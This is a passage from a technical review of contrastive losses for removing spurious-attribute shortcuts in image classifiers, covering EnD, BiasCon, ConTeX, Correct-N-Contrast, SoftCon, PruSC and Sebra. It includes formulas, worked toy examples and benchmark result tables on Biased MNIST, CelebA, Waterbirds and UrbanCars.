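Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto (2021), in *EnD*, add two penalty terms to the usual classification loss. The terms act on the normalised embeddings just before the final layer. Let $S_b$ be the images in a batch of size $M$ that have attribute value $b$, let $B$ be the number of attribute values, and let $J(i)$ be the images that share the anchor's class but not its attribute. The penalty is

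$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{EnD}}=\alpha\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b}\frac{1}{|S_b|^2}\sum_{i,j\in S_b}|z_i\cdot z_j|\;+\;\beta\Big(1-\frac{1}{M}\sum_i\frac{1}{|J(i)|}\sum_{j\in J(i)}z_i\cdot z_j\Big).$$

The *disentangling* term pushes apart all images with the same attribute, whatever their class. Because of the absolute value, it is lowest when the embeddings are perpendicular rather than opposite. The *entangling* term pulls together same-class images with different attributes. Tartaglione and colleagues considered pulling together all images of a class, but decided against it because the classification loss already does this and pairs that share the attribute could reintroduce it into the embeddings.

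The entangling term accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. On Biased MNIST with 99.7% of the digits in their usual colour, Tartaglione and colleagues report an unbiased accuracy of 33.4% for ordinary training, 45.7% with the disentangling term alone, 75.4% with the entangling term alone and 83.7% with both. The toy example suggests why. Suppose $p = 0.95$ and the encoder places its two clusters at right angles. If the clusters are the classes, the disentangling term is about 0.905 and the entangling term is 0. If the clusters are the attribute values, both terms are 1. The disentangling term is therefore almost the same for a good embedding as for a bad one. It can still help when a class has no bias-conflicting images in the batch, because the entangling term then has no pairs to act on.

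EnD also takes effect late. In a run where 99.5% of the digits had their usual colour, the network learned the colour within a few epochs. Once the classification loss was small enough for EnD's terms to dominate, accuracy on unbiased images rose quickly, while accuracy on images with the usual colours briefly dropped.

### BiasCon

Hong and Yang (2021), in *Unbiased Classification Through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning*, keep the form of SupCon and change only the positives:

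$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BiasCon}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\frac{1}{|J(i)|}\sum_{j\in J(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\in A(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

The batch contains two altered copies of each of $N$ images, and $J(i)$ and $A(i)$ are defined as before. Same-class images that share the attribute appear only in the denominator, so the loss pushes them away from the anchor, as it does images of another class. Under this formula, even the other altered copy of the anchor's image is a negative.

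In the first section's invented batch, the anchor is a cow on grass. BiasCon pulls it toward the cow on sand with a weight of almost 1, compared with 0.5 under SupCon. BiasCon also pushes it away from the other cow on grass with a weight of 0.73, compared with 0.23 under SupCon, and away from the camel on grass with a weight of 0.27 under both losses. EnD's disentangling term would push the anchor equally hard from both of the other images on grass, because its weights don't depend on how close the images are.

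In the toy calculation, BiasCon's penalty on the shortcut is $2/\tau$ for any $p$, provided that the batch contains some positives.

### Which loss stops pushing?

An obvious objection to EnD and BiasCon is that pushing images of cows on grass apart could damage the class itself. Hong and Yang argue in their appendix that this problem affects EnD but not BiasCon. Their argument uses a limit from *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020), which studies contrastive learning without labels.

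1. For one anchor $i$ and one positive $j$, the loss equals $\log\big(1+\sum_{k\ne j}\exp((z_i\cdot z_k-z_i\cdot z_j)/\tau)\big)$.
2. As the temperature falls towards zero, every term with $z_i\cdot z_k<z_i\cdot z_j$ vanishes, and the largest of the remaining terms dominates. The loss then behaves like

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\max\Big(0,\;\max_{k\neq j}\,z_i\cdot z_k-z_i\cdot z_j\Big).$$

3. An image in the denominator therefore matters only if it is closer to the anchor than the positive is. Once cows on sand are as close to the anchor as other cows on grass, and camels are further away, this expression is zero.

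EnD has no such stopping point. Most images on grass are cows, so an encoder that groups cows perfectly still has a disentangling term of about 0.905 in the toy example. It could avoid this penalty by making every image's embedding perpendicular to every other, which would raise the entangling term from 0 to 1. The EnD loss alone is therefore lower for an embedding with no class information whenever $0.905\,\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. In practice, the classification loss counteracts this, but the two losses then conflict.

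Hong and Yang describe their conclusion as a rough argument, and it holds only approximately at their temperature of 0.07. If the batch contains the anchor and one other image from each group, the class-only embedding has a BiasCon loss of about 0.69, not zero, because the cow on sand and the other cow on grass each account for half of the total similarity. The attribute-only embedding has a loss of about 29.3. At the class-only embedding, the pull toward the cow on sand and the push away from the other cow on grass are equal and cancel out.

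The mix of images determines whether the class-only embedding minimizes the BiasCon loss. In the toy example, it does so at any temperature if the batch is large and the groups are equal in size. If 95% of each class is bias-aligned, some other embeddings have a lower loss. For example, an encoder could gather the rare cows on sand in a tight cluster, scatter the common cows on grass around it, each at 60 degrees from it, and arrange the camels the same way on the opposite side. At a temperature of 0.07, the average loss would be about 2.2 lower than for the class-only embedding, although the attribute would still affect the embedding. Hong and Yang's oversampling of rare combinations reduces this advantage.

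When Wang and Liu trained on the zero-temperature loss, the network learned nothing useful. At infinite temperature, the contrastive loss becomes a weighted sum of similarities, much like EnD's. That version worked, but clearly less well than the ordinary loss. It became competitive once Wang and Liu kept only the negatives closest to the anchor. Their experiments had no class or attribute labels, but the results support the idea that a loss should concentrate on close negatives.

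### Why BiasCon needs a classification loss

BiasCon never directly pulls a cow on grass towards another cow on grass. The two can end up together only because both move towards the cows on sand, and at a correlation of 99.9% there are very few of those. If a batch has none, BiasCon has no positives for the anchor at all. Hong and Yang therefore train with BiasCon and cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, at the same time:

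$$\mathcal{L}=w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{BiasCon}}$$

Cross-entropy gives every image of a class the same target, including those that share the attribute. Barbano and colleagues derive a similar explanation from their distance conditions. BiasCon requires the negatives to be further away than the positives with a different attribute, but has no such requirement for same-class images that share the attribute.

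Adding cross-entropy to BiasCon made a clear difference in Hong and Yang's experiments, even though the weight $w$ was only 0.01 in all of them. When they trained the encoder with BiasCon alone and then fitted a classifier on the frozen embeddings, as Khosla and colleagues did with SupCon, unbiased accuracy fell from 94.5% to 85.4% at 99.9% correlation and from 97.7% to 93.4% at 99%.

### Results with attribute labels

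The table shows unbiased accuracy (%) on Biased MNIST in Hong and Yang's experiments for different shares of training digits in their usual colour. The last two rows are variants of BiasCon that use different pairs.

| Method | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.8 | 62.5 | 79.5 | 90.8 |
| EnD | 59.5 | 82.7 | 94.0 | 94.8 |
| BiasCon | 94.5 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
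| BiasCon without extra image alterations or oversampling | 86.6 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 97.6 |
| Same-class, same-attribute pairs ignored | 81.2 | 83.8 | 85.3 | 85.9 |
| All same-class pairs pulled, only bias-sharing pairs pushed | 11.6 | 20.5 | 26.8 | 35.7 |

BiasCon's lead over EnD is 35 points at 99.9% correlation and 3 points at 99%. Without the extra image alterations and oversampling, the lead at 99.9% is 27 points, so most of it seems to come from the loss. At 95% correlation, EnD reached 98.3% accuracy and BiasCon without those additions reached 97.8%. If EnD does harm by pushing apart images that share both class and spurious attribute, the harm shows only when exceptions to the correlation are very rare.

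At the strongest correlation, 99.9%, Barbano and colleagues got 15.1% when they retrained BiasCon with cross-entropy but without colour changes or oversampling, whereas Hong and Yang got 86.6%. The two groups' results agree to within 0.3 points at 99.5% and 99%, so the loss may be unreliable at 99.9% without changes to the sampling or images. EnD's results are more consistent, since Tartaglione and colleagues reported 52.3% at 99.9% and 96.0% at 99%.

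The fifth row of the table is the most direct test of whether to push same-class, same-attribute images apart. The variant that ignores these pairs scored 13 points lower at 99.9% and 12 points lower at 99%. Hong and Yang explain that this variant doesn't penalise an encoder for placing same-class images with the same attribute closer together than those with different attributes. Suppose the cows on grass form one cluster and the cows on sand another, with a similarity of 0.5 between the clusters, while the camels have a similarity of −0.5 to both. With one image from each group and a temperature of 0.07, the variant's loss is almost zero, compared with about 7.1 for BiasCon, so training with the variant does little to merge the two clusters of cows.

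Cross-entropy may have had too little weight in these runs, which would make the test less reliable. At 99%, the variant was 5 points less accurate than ordinary training, and the variant in the last row was 55 points less accurate, which is surprising for losses that use more information. The last row uses the same choice of pairs as FSCL, but Park and colleagues trained FSCL differently and tested it on much weaker correlations, so the result is weak evidence about their method.

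Hong and Yang also tried a third variant, which trained the encoder with two contrastive losses and no cross-entropy. One loss grouped images by class, and the other pushed apart all images with the same attribute. This variant reached 60.3% at 99.9%, about the same as EnD. This is some evidence that EnD is limited by pushing apart all images that share an attribute, and not just by the linear form of its penalty.

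Women outnumber men among both the blond and the dark-haired people in CelebA, so Hong and Yang removed most of the dark-haired women from the training set. This left 18,279 blond women, 53,577 dark-haired men, 1,558 dark-haired women and 1,098 blond men. The last two groups are bias-conflicting. The table gives the accuracy (%) of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet for hair colour and for a second task, heavy makeup.

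| Method | Blond, unbiased | Blond, bias-conflicting | Makeup, bias-conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.0 | 59.0 | 55.2 |
| EnD | 86.9 | 76.4 | 53.3 |
| BiasCon | 90.0 | 85.1 | 61.3 |

The methods rank in the same order for hair colour as on Biased MNIST, although BiasBal, Hong and Yang's classification loss without pairs, reached 87.4% on the bias-conflicting images, slightly higher than BiasCon. For makeup, EnD did no better than ordinary training, and BiasCon gained only 6 points.

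Tartaglione and colleagues report a higher figure, 87.5%, for EnD on bias-conflicting images in the blond-hair task. But they used the full training set, in which dark-haired women are common, so one of the two bias-conflicting groups was no longer rare. Their result therefore doesn't show that EnD outperforms BiasCon. Hong and Yang also found EnD very sensitive to its settings, so it seems to need careful tuning.

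### Pulling and pushing the same pair

Deng and Yang (2025), in *Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss*, propose a loss that does both. They call it ConTeX. For an anchor $i$ whose altered copy is $i'$, the loss is

$$-\frac{\lambda}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\in N(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}-(1-\lambda)\log\Big(1+\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_{i'}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\in A(i)\setminus\{i'\}}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}\Big).$$

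The first term is SupCon without the positives in the denominator. It pulls the anchor towards all images of its class and pushes it away from images of other classes, the set $N(i)$. The second term pulls the anchor towards its own altered copy and pushes it away from every other image, including those of its class. Deng and Yang set $\lambda$ to 0.7, which gives the first term more weight.

The second term could weaken a shortcut. If nearly all images of a digit have the same background colour, that colour can't help the encoder tell the anchor's copy from the other images of that digit, so the encoder must also encode something else, such as the shape of the strokes. However, this does not train the encoder to discard the background colour.

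Deng and Yang report that, with attribute labels, ConTeX reached 95.0% accuracy on Biased MNIST at 99.9% correlation, compared with 92.8% for BiasCon when they retrained it. The two methods were within half a point of each other at 99% and 99.5%, but the gap was larger at stronger correlations. At 99.97%, ConTeX reached 90.4%, BiasCon 67.5% and EnD 10.6%. At 99.99%, ConTeX reached 44.7% and BiasCon 17.7%. On CelebA, unbiased accuracy for blond hair was 91.0% with ConTeX and 90.5% with BiasCon. For heavy makeup, it was 83.3% with ConTeX and 76.3% with BiasCon.

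It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from the loss. Deng and Yang write that they used attribute labels in training when these were available, but their formula doesn't include the attribute. Without the labels, ConTeX's accuracy at 99.9% was 74.0%, 21 points lower, so the labels must have affected training in some other way, perhaps through the choice of batches. Their standard image augmentations also include random hue changes and conversion to grey. If they used these on Biased MNIST, the augmentations would have trained the encoder to ignore colour. The gradient they derive for the second term is also the gradient of ordinary InfoNCE, not of the formula they print.

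### The choices side by side

FairKL, from Barbano and colleagues, separates same-class, same-attribute pairs only if they are closer together than same-class pairs with different attributes. *Sebra* (2025) takes all its negatives from the anchor's own class, so only the cross-entropy loss separates the classes. It ranks the images in each class by how strongly they appear to follow the spurious correlation, then pushes apart images of equal rank and pulls the anchor towards images further down the ranking.

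A version of FSCL for training without class labels has to push apart images that share both class and spurious attribute, because it can't tell which images share a class. *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes this version as pulling together two altered copies of the same image, with the images that share the anchor's attribute in the loss's denominator.

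The table shows how each contrastive loss, without any cross-entropy term, treats pairs of different images. For methods that infer the attribute, the entries describe the case where the inference is correct.

| Method | Same class, same attribute | Same class, different attribute | Different class, same attribute | Different class, different attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon | pulled | pulled | pushed | pushed |
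| SpurCon | pulled, lower weight | pulled, highest weight | pushed | pushed |
| ε-SupInfoNCE with FairKL | pulled, distances matched | pulled, distances matched | pushed, distances matched | pushed, distances matched |
| FSCL | pulled | pulled | pushed | ignored |
| FSCL without class labels | pushed | ignored | pushed | ignored |
| Correct-N-Contrast | ignored | pulled | pushed | ignored |
| EnD | pushed | pulled | pushed | ignored |
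| BiasCon | pushed | pulled | pushed | pushed |
| *Sebra* | pushed | pulled | ignored | ignored |
| ConTeX | pulled and pushed | pulled and pushed | pushed | pushed |

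## How are pairs chosen when nobody has labelled the attribute?

FSCL, EnD and BiasCon require a label for the spurious attribute of every training image, but most datasets have only class labels. Someone would have to notice the shortcut and then label thousands of images for it. Several methods avoid this work by estimating the attribute from a neural network that has learned the shortcut. If a classifier distinguishes cows from camels by the ground alone, it labels every animal on grass "cow", so two images with the same prediction show the same type of ground.

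*Sebra* cites a 2022 proof by Lin and colleagues that an algorithm can't discover biases without extra assumptions or extra data. If nearly all cows stand on grass, the images and class labels alone don't determine whether "cow" refers to the animal or the pasture. Four methods make different assumptions about the shortcut. One uses a network's predictions, another uses the distances between its embeddings, a third uses clusters of embeddings, and the fourth uses the order in which the network learns the images.

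### Correct-N-Contrast: pairs from a classifier's predictions

Correct-N-Contrast (CnC) trains two networks. The first is an ERM classifier trained with a strong penalty on large weights or for only a few epochs. Without this regularisation, ERM eventually fits even the exceptions in the training set, so its predictions match the class labels and contain no further information about the background. The network that Sagawa and colleagues stopped after one pass through the data would classify birds poorly but would be useful for detecting backgrounds.

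CnC records one prediction $\hat y$ for each training image. This is either the class with the highest score or the image's cluster when the embeddings are grouped into as many clusters as there are classes. Zhang and colleagues got better results with clusters.

The second network has the same architecture but starts afresh. For an anchor $i$, CnC samples $M$ positives that have the anchor's class but a different recorded prediction, and $N$ negatives that have another class but the same recorded prediction. The contrastive loss for the anchor is

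$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_m^{+}/\tau)}{\sum_{m'=1}^{M}\exp(z_i\cdot z_{m'}^{+}/\tau)+\sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp(z_i\cdot z_n^{-}/\tau)},$$

where $z^{+}$ and $z^{-}$ are the embeddings of positives and negatives. The full loss is $\lambda$ times this term plus $1-\lambda$ times the cross-entropy of all the images in the batch. If the predictions match the attribute and $M=N$, these are the pairs for which the toy calculation gave a penalty of $2/\tau$ on the shortcut, however rare the exceptions are.

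CnC applies its loss directly to the encoder's output, without SupCon's projection network, because Zhang and colleagues want the encoder to discard the spurious attribute. If the loss were applied after a projection network, that network could learn some of the invariance, and the encoder could still retain properties such as colour.

### One waterbird on land

Suppose that one of the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set is a gull in front of a bamboo forest.

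1. The first network classifies the gull as a landbird. CnC records the class "waterbird" and the prediction "landbird".
2. In the second stage, CnC starts from an image that the first network classified correctly, such as a duck on a lake. The duck's positives are waterbirds with the prediction "landbird", so CnC may pick the gull. The duck's negatives are landbirds with the prediction "waterbird", such as a sparrow over the ocean. The loss pulls the duck towards the gull and pushes it away from the sparrow.
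3. The gull and the duck swap roles. The gull's positives are the duck and other waterbirds that the first network classified correctly. Its negatives are landbirds with the prediction "landbird", most of which also have a forest behind them. The loss pushes the gull away from these birds.
4. Cross-entropy trains the second network to label the gull, and every other image in the batch, with its true class.
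5. When the anchor is a landbird on land, CnC can pick the gull as a negative.

If the first network had classified the gull correctly, CnC would have treated it as a waterbird on water. The loss would then have pulled it towards other waterbirds on land, which have the same kind of background as the gull.

CnC uses rare images far more often than ordinary training, which uses each image once per epoch. The training set has roughly 1,060 waterbirds on water but only 56 on land. If the first network separated the backgrounds perfectly and each image served once as the starting anchor, all the waterbirds on water would draw their positives from those 56 images, and the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land would draw their negatives from them. With one positive and one negative per anchor, each of the 56 would appear about 19 times per epoch as a positive and about 62 times as a negative. Sampling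 more per anchor would raise these counts proportionally. Some of CnC's improvement over ERM could therefore come from showing the network the rare images more often.

### CnC's results

The comparison with JTT (Just Train Twice) helps to separate the two explanations. JTT also trains a first ERM model, but then trains a second one with extra copies of the images that the first misclassified, without a contrastive loss. PGI (Predictive Group Invariance) infers groups from an ERM model and trains for similar predictions on same-class images from different groups. Group DRO uses true group labels and minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. The table gives the worst-group accuracy and then the average accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report, in per cent.

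| Method | Attribute labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA, blond hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 62.6 / 97.3 | 47.7 / 94.9 |
| PGI | no | 79.5 / 95.5 | 85.3 / 87.3 |
| JTT | no | 83.8 / 89.3 | 81.5 / 88.1 |
| CnC | no | 88.5 / 90.9 | 88.8 / 89.9 |
| Group DRO | yes | 89.9 / 92.0 | 88.9 / 93.9 |
| CnC with true attribute labels | yes | 90.1 / 92.4 | 89.2 / 92.6 |

CnC's worst-group accuracy was 4.7 points higher than JTT's on Waterbirds and 7.3 points higher on CelebA, so showing the model rare images more often probably doesn't explain all of CnC's improvement. On CelebA, however, CnC led PGI, the strongest competing method without attribute labels, by only 3.5 points. On a version of Colored MNIST in which 99.5% of the digits had their usual colour, CnC's worst-group accuracy was 77.4% and the best competing method's was 76.4%, a difference within the variation between runs. CnC's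 average accuracy was also 5 to 6 points lower than ERM's.

Using true attribute labels instead of the recorded predictions raised worst-group accuracy by 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA, so estimating the attribute lowered it only slightly on both. Some pairs affect the loss more than others, and removing either of CnC's criteria for choosing negatives lowered worst-group accuracy on both datasets.

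Zhang and colleagues report that the first network predicted the spurious attribute with 94.7% accuracy on Waterbirds and 84.0% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, guessing that every bird in the training set has its usual background would be right for 95% of the images but would find none of the exceptions. About 240 of the 4,795 training images are exceptions (bias-conflicting), and an accuracy of 94.7% corresponds to about 254 errors. The accuracy alone is therefore compatible with finding nearly all of the exceptions or almost none, although CnC's results suggest that the network found many. On CelebA, the equivalent guess, that blond people are women and dark-haired people are men, would be right only about 55% of the time because many women have dark hair, so the 84.0% accuracy shows that the first network's output depended strongly on gender.

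CnC requires assuming that its first network, a regularised classifier, relies on the spurious attribute more than on the class, and that this network's output divides the images along that attribute. It doesn't require knowing what the attribute is, but someone has to decide how strongly to regularise the network, which is difficult without any images whose attribute is known.

### SoftCon: distances in a deliberately limited network

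If researchers know what kind of shortcut to expect, they can build a network that can learn little else. Hong and Yang do this in SoftCon, their version of BiasCon for data without attribute labels. For Biased MNIST, they use a convolutional network whose filters cover only one pixel, so it can detect the background colour but not the shape of the strokes. For ImageNet, where the suspected shortcut is texture, they use BagNet18, whose features depend on small patches of the image.

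They train the limited network on the class labels first. When 99.5% of the digits had their usual colour, the network gave digits with the same background colour nearly identical embeddings and digits with different colours distant ones. SoftCon uses these distances as weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SoftCon}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\frac{1}{C(i)}\sum_{j\in P(i)}d(w_i,w_j)\,\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\in A(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

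Here $w_i$ is the limited network's embedding of image $i$, $z_i$ is the main network's normalised embedding, and $d(w_i,w_j)$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity of $w_i$ and $w_j$. As in SupCon, $P(i)$ contains all the images of the anchor's class. The factor $C(i)$ is the sum of the distances over $P(i)$, so the weights for each anchor add up to 1. SoftCon would be identical to BiasCon if the distance were 0 for every pair that shares the attribute and the same positive number for every other pair.

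The small distances can add up. In an invented example, an anchor has 199 same-class partners with its colour, each at a distance of 0.02, and one partner with another colour at a distance of 1. This single exception receives 20% of the total weight, compared with 0.5% in SupCon and 100% in BiasCon. With 999 same-coloured partners, its share falls to about 5%, so the weights become less effective as exceptions become rarer.

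Hong and Yang counter this by oversampling. For each image, they add up its distances to 1,024 randomly chosen images of the same class. A large sum suggests that few of those images share its attribute, so they include the image in batches more often, up to a limit.

The table gives unbiased accuracy (%) on Biased MNIST for methods trained without attribute labels, at different shares of training digits in their usual colour. ReBias, the method of Bahng and colleagues, also uses the one-pixel network, but trains the main network to learn features independent of that network's. LfF (Learning from Failure) gives more weight to images with a high loss early in training.

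| Method | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.8 | 57.2 | 74.5 | 88.9 |
| ReBias | 26.5 | 65.8 | 75.4 | 88.4 |
| LfF | 15.3 | 63.7 | 90.3 | 95.1 |
| SoftCon | 65.0 | 88.6 | 93.1 | 95.2 |

SoftCon did far better than ReBias with the same kind of limited network, so its gain comes from how it uses the distances as well as from knowing that the shortcut is a colour. LfF doesn't use this knowledge and was just as accurate at 99%, but its accuracy varied widely between runs at 99.7% and it failed at 99.9%.

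At the strongest correlation, SoftCon was 29.5 points less accurate than BiasCon with true labels, and at 99% it was 2.5 points less accurate. Part of this gap comes from evaluating the two methods differently. Hong and Yang reported BiasCon's accuracy at the best epoch on an unbiased validation set, but SoftCon's at the end of training, because they assumed that nobody could construct such a set without attribute labels.

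On the nine-class version of ImageNet, SoftCon raised unbiased accuracy by 1.4 points over ordinary training, to 94.1%, and accuracy on ImageNet-A by 3.6 points, to 34.1%. None of the five other methods compared improved on ordinary training by more than half a point on either measure. SoftCon also raised accuracy on the ordinary test images, from 94.0% to 95.3%.

SoftCon's assumption is more specific than CnC's. The user must know what form the shortcut takes and have a network that can detect it but can't detect the class. Colour and texture suit this approach because they are visible in a single pixel or a small patch. For a shortcut such as gender in CelebA, it is harder to see what kind of network could detect it but not hair colour.

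### Clusters in a fully trained network

A classifier that has fitted its training data almost perfectly makes too few errors for CnC to use, and anyone who receives only the finished network can't go back to an earlier stage of its training. In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) therefore use the network's embeddings. They assume that images with the same spurious attribute have similar embeddings even when the network classifies all of them correctly.

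PruSC uses k-means to group the embeddings of an ordinary ERM network into eight clusters. An anchor's positives are images of its class in other clusters, and its negatives are images of any class in its own cluster. The contrastive loss has the same form as CnC's. If each cluster corresponds to one attribute value, PruSC treats pairs as EnD does, pushing apart images that share both class and attribute.

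The method chooses negatives this way because the anchor's own cluster may not supply enough bias-sharing pairs. The clusters of a fully trained network usually contain few images of a second class. Without enough such pairs, the method must rely on the loss to break up the clusters as a whole.

To show that clusters follow the attribute, Le and colleagues measured the *purity* of eight clusters on CelebA, meaning the share of images that have the most common value in their cluster. Purity was 97.0% for hair colour and 97.3% for gender. But their training set, much like the one Hong and Yang used, leaves out most dark-haired women, so hair colour and gender agree in 96.4% of the images. Clusters that separated the images perfectly by hair colour alone would therefore still have a purity of 96.4% for gender. The measured 97.3% is weak evidence that gender shapes the clusters beyond its correlation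 with hair colour.

PruSC also does more than choose pairs:

1. It selects about 10% of the training images, with equal numbers from each class. These include images in clusters where at least 90% of the images belong to another class, such as a blond man among dark-haired men. It draws the rest evenly from the other suitable clusters.
2. It freezes the network's weights and learns which of them to keep, using cross-entropy, a penalty on the number of weights kept, and the contrastive loss. About half of the weights remain.
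3. It trains the remaining weights for a few more epochs on the selected images with cross-entropy alone.

The table shows worst-group accuracy (%). The skin-lesion task is to distinguish malignant from benign lesions. Nearly half of the benign training photographs show a coloured patch on the patient's skin, but none of the malignant ones do. Le and colleagues digitally added patches to malignant photographs for the test. DFR retrains only a network's final layer, using data with groups of equal size.

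| Method | Attribute labels | CelebA | Skin lesions | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 49.7 | 34.4 | 74.9 |
| Final layer retrained on PruSC's selected images | none | 67.7 | 48.8 | 75.5 |
| PruSC | none | 89.7 | 75.1 | 82.5 |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 88.7 | 59.0 | 87.0 |
| DFR | training and validation | 88.3 | 77.7 | 91.5 |

The skin-lesion result is notable because PruSC never trained on a malignant lesion with a patch, whereas Group DRO and DFR received artificial examples of this group. On CelebA, PruSC's 89.7% isn't comparable with the 88.8% that Zhang and colleagues report for CnC, because the training sets differ.

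In further tests on CelebA with a smaller network, a ResNet-18, the full PruSC procedure reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.6%. Pruning and retraining without the contrastive loss gave 41.8%. Retraining the whole network on the selected images, with neither pruning nor a contrastive loss, gave 78.9%. The contrastive loss is therefore necessary when PruSC prunes the network, but the full procedure is only 10.7 points better than retraining on the selected images.

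Le and colleagues also changed the source of the groups while keeping the same training settings. Worst-group accuracy was 84.8% with true gender labels and 64.9% with groups derived from the errors of an early version of the classifier. Surprisingly, clusters did better than true labels. This may be because the eight clusters also capture other attributes, such as age or beards, or because settings chosen for clusters don't suit two large groups.

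The low result with classification errors is not a fair test of CnC's rule, because Le and colleagues grouped images by whether they were classified correctly, while CnC groups them by predicted class. Le and colleagues' grouping would put a misclassified blond man with a misclassified dark-haired woman, although they differ in gender. CnC would put him with the dark-haired men.

PruSC requires the shortcut to form clusters, and enough clusters to separate its values. On CelebA, results were low and unstable with fewer than eight clusters and fairly stable with more. It doesn't require there to be only one shortcut. When Le and colleagues divided the test images by beard instead of gender, accuracy on blond people with beards was 42.3% for ERM and 92.1% for PruSC. However, there were only 64 such images, and a method that corrects for gender would also help on most of them.

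### Labels in the validation set

"Without attribute labels" often means only that the training images have none. Many methods still use group labels on the validation images to choose the learning rate, the regularisation and the number of epochs. Le and colleagues put CnC among these methods, while PruSC uses no group labels at any stage.

The distinction matters especially on Waterbirds, because its creators removed the correlation between bird and background from the validation set. Retraining the final layer on PruSC's class-balanced selection of training images gave a worst-group accuracy of 75.5%. Le and colleagues point out that LaBonte and colleagues reported 92.6% for the same kind of retraining on a class-balanced selection from the validation set. Neither selection required attribute labels for individual images, but only the second used data without the correlation. Some of the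 gap between CnC's 88.5% and PruSC's 82.5% on Waterbirds may therefore reflect the different information available to them. Their ERM baselines also differ, at 62.6% for CnC and 74.9% for PruSC.

### Sebra: pairs from the order of learning

A single prediction describes an image only coarsely when there are several shortcuts. An ERM network trained on UrbanCars still classifies most cars correctly when only one of the two cues is misleading, so a method that relied on the network's errors would treat most of these images as bias-aligned.

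*Sebra* instead ranks the images in each class from most to least spurious. In its example, cows usually appear on grass in daylight and camels usually appear in the desert at night. A network first learns to distinguish the backgrounds. If the training procedure then removes the images that follow this correlation, the network learns to use the lighting. The network has to learn the animals only after the procedure also removes the images that follow the lighting correlation.

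The procedure repeats the following steps in every epoch.

1. It computes the probability $p$ that the network assigns to the correct class of each remaining image. If $p$ exceeds a threshold, which was 0.75 on UrbanCars, the image leaves the training set for good, and the current epoch becomes its rank.
2. It gives each remaining image a weight of $p^{1/\beta}$ in the cross-entropy loss and updates the network. At $\beta=1.25$, the setting for UrbanCars, an image with $p=0.6$ has a weight of 0.66 and one with $p=0.2$ has a weight of 0.28.
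3. If several images leave in the same epoch, it orders them by weight, with the highest first.

Images that never leave come last in the ranking. Unlike JTT, this procedure emphasises images that are already easy, so that the network learns one shortcut thoroughly before learning the next.

*Sebra* checks its ranking on UrbanCars against the expected order: images that follow both correlations, then only the stronger one, then only the weaker one, then neither. Kendall's $\tau$, which measures agreement between two orderings and is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.85. Ranking images by when ordinary ERM learned them gave only 0.12. Removing images once they were learned raised this to 0.79, and adding the weights raised it to 0.85. On CelebA, with smiling as the class and gender and age as shortcuts, Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.69.

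A second network then trains on cross-entropy and the contrastive loss, which pulls the anchor towards later-ranked images of its class and pushes it away from those of equal rank. If the ranks match the four groups in UrbanCars exactly, an anchor that follows both correlations has about 390 possible positives, all of which break at least one correlation. About half have a different background and about half have a different object, compared with 5% for each in SupCon. Most positives still share one shortcut with the anchor, but nearly all of them no longer share the same one.

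The table gives results on UrbanCars. The first column of figures is accuracy (%) on images with the same mix of cues as the training set. The other columns show how many percentage points accuracy changed when one or both cues contradicted the class.

| Method | Training mix | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
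| LfF | 97.2 | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 |
| JTT | 95.8 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| *Sebra* | 92.5 | −6.5 | −7.8 | −17.3 |
| Group DRO, with labels for both attributes | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

JTT and LfF reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object. The ranking reduced both and came close to group DRO when both cues were misleading. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 75.7% for group DRO. *Sebra* also gives a worst-group accuracy of 33.2% for ERM, but this can't come from the same runs as the table, where ERM's accuracy with both cues misleading was 28.4%.

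Results on other datasets point in the same direction:

- In the smiling task on CelebA, accuracy fell by 20.4 points when both age and gender were misleading, compared with 43.8 points for ERM. Average accuracy on the training mix was lower, at 88.6% instead of 96.4%.
- On BAR, a collection of photographs of six actions in which each action usually occurs in a particular kind of place, accuracy on unusual places was 75.4%. ERM reached 68.0% and the best rival 69.9%.
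- On ImageNet, adding a watermark to the images lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, compared with 26.6 for ERM and 15.7 for JTT.

*Sebra* used a small validation set with attribute labels to choose the settings for CelebA and UrbanCars, but not for BAR, so the method can also work without such labels. *Sebra* doesn't compare its results with CnC's or test the ranking with a different loss, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the ranking and how much from the contrastive training. On UrbanCars, the ranking took 5 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 52 minutes for the contrastive training and 32 for ordinary ERM.

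The method assumes that the more spurious cues an image contains, the sooner the network learns it. *Sebra* shows that on UrbanCars, the loss fell much faster for images with spurious cues than for images without them. This is direct evidence, but only for one dataset of composite images, whose shortcuts are easy to learn by design. If the class were easier to learn than the attribute, the ranking would reflect something else, such as how typical each animal looks. *Sebra* also warns that the ranking can fail when some classes have far more images than others.

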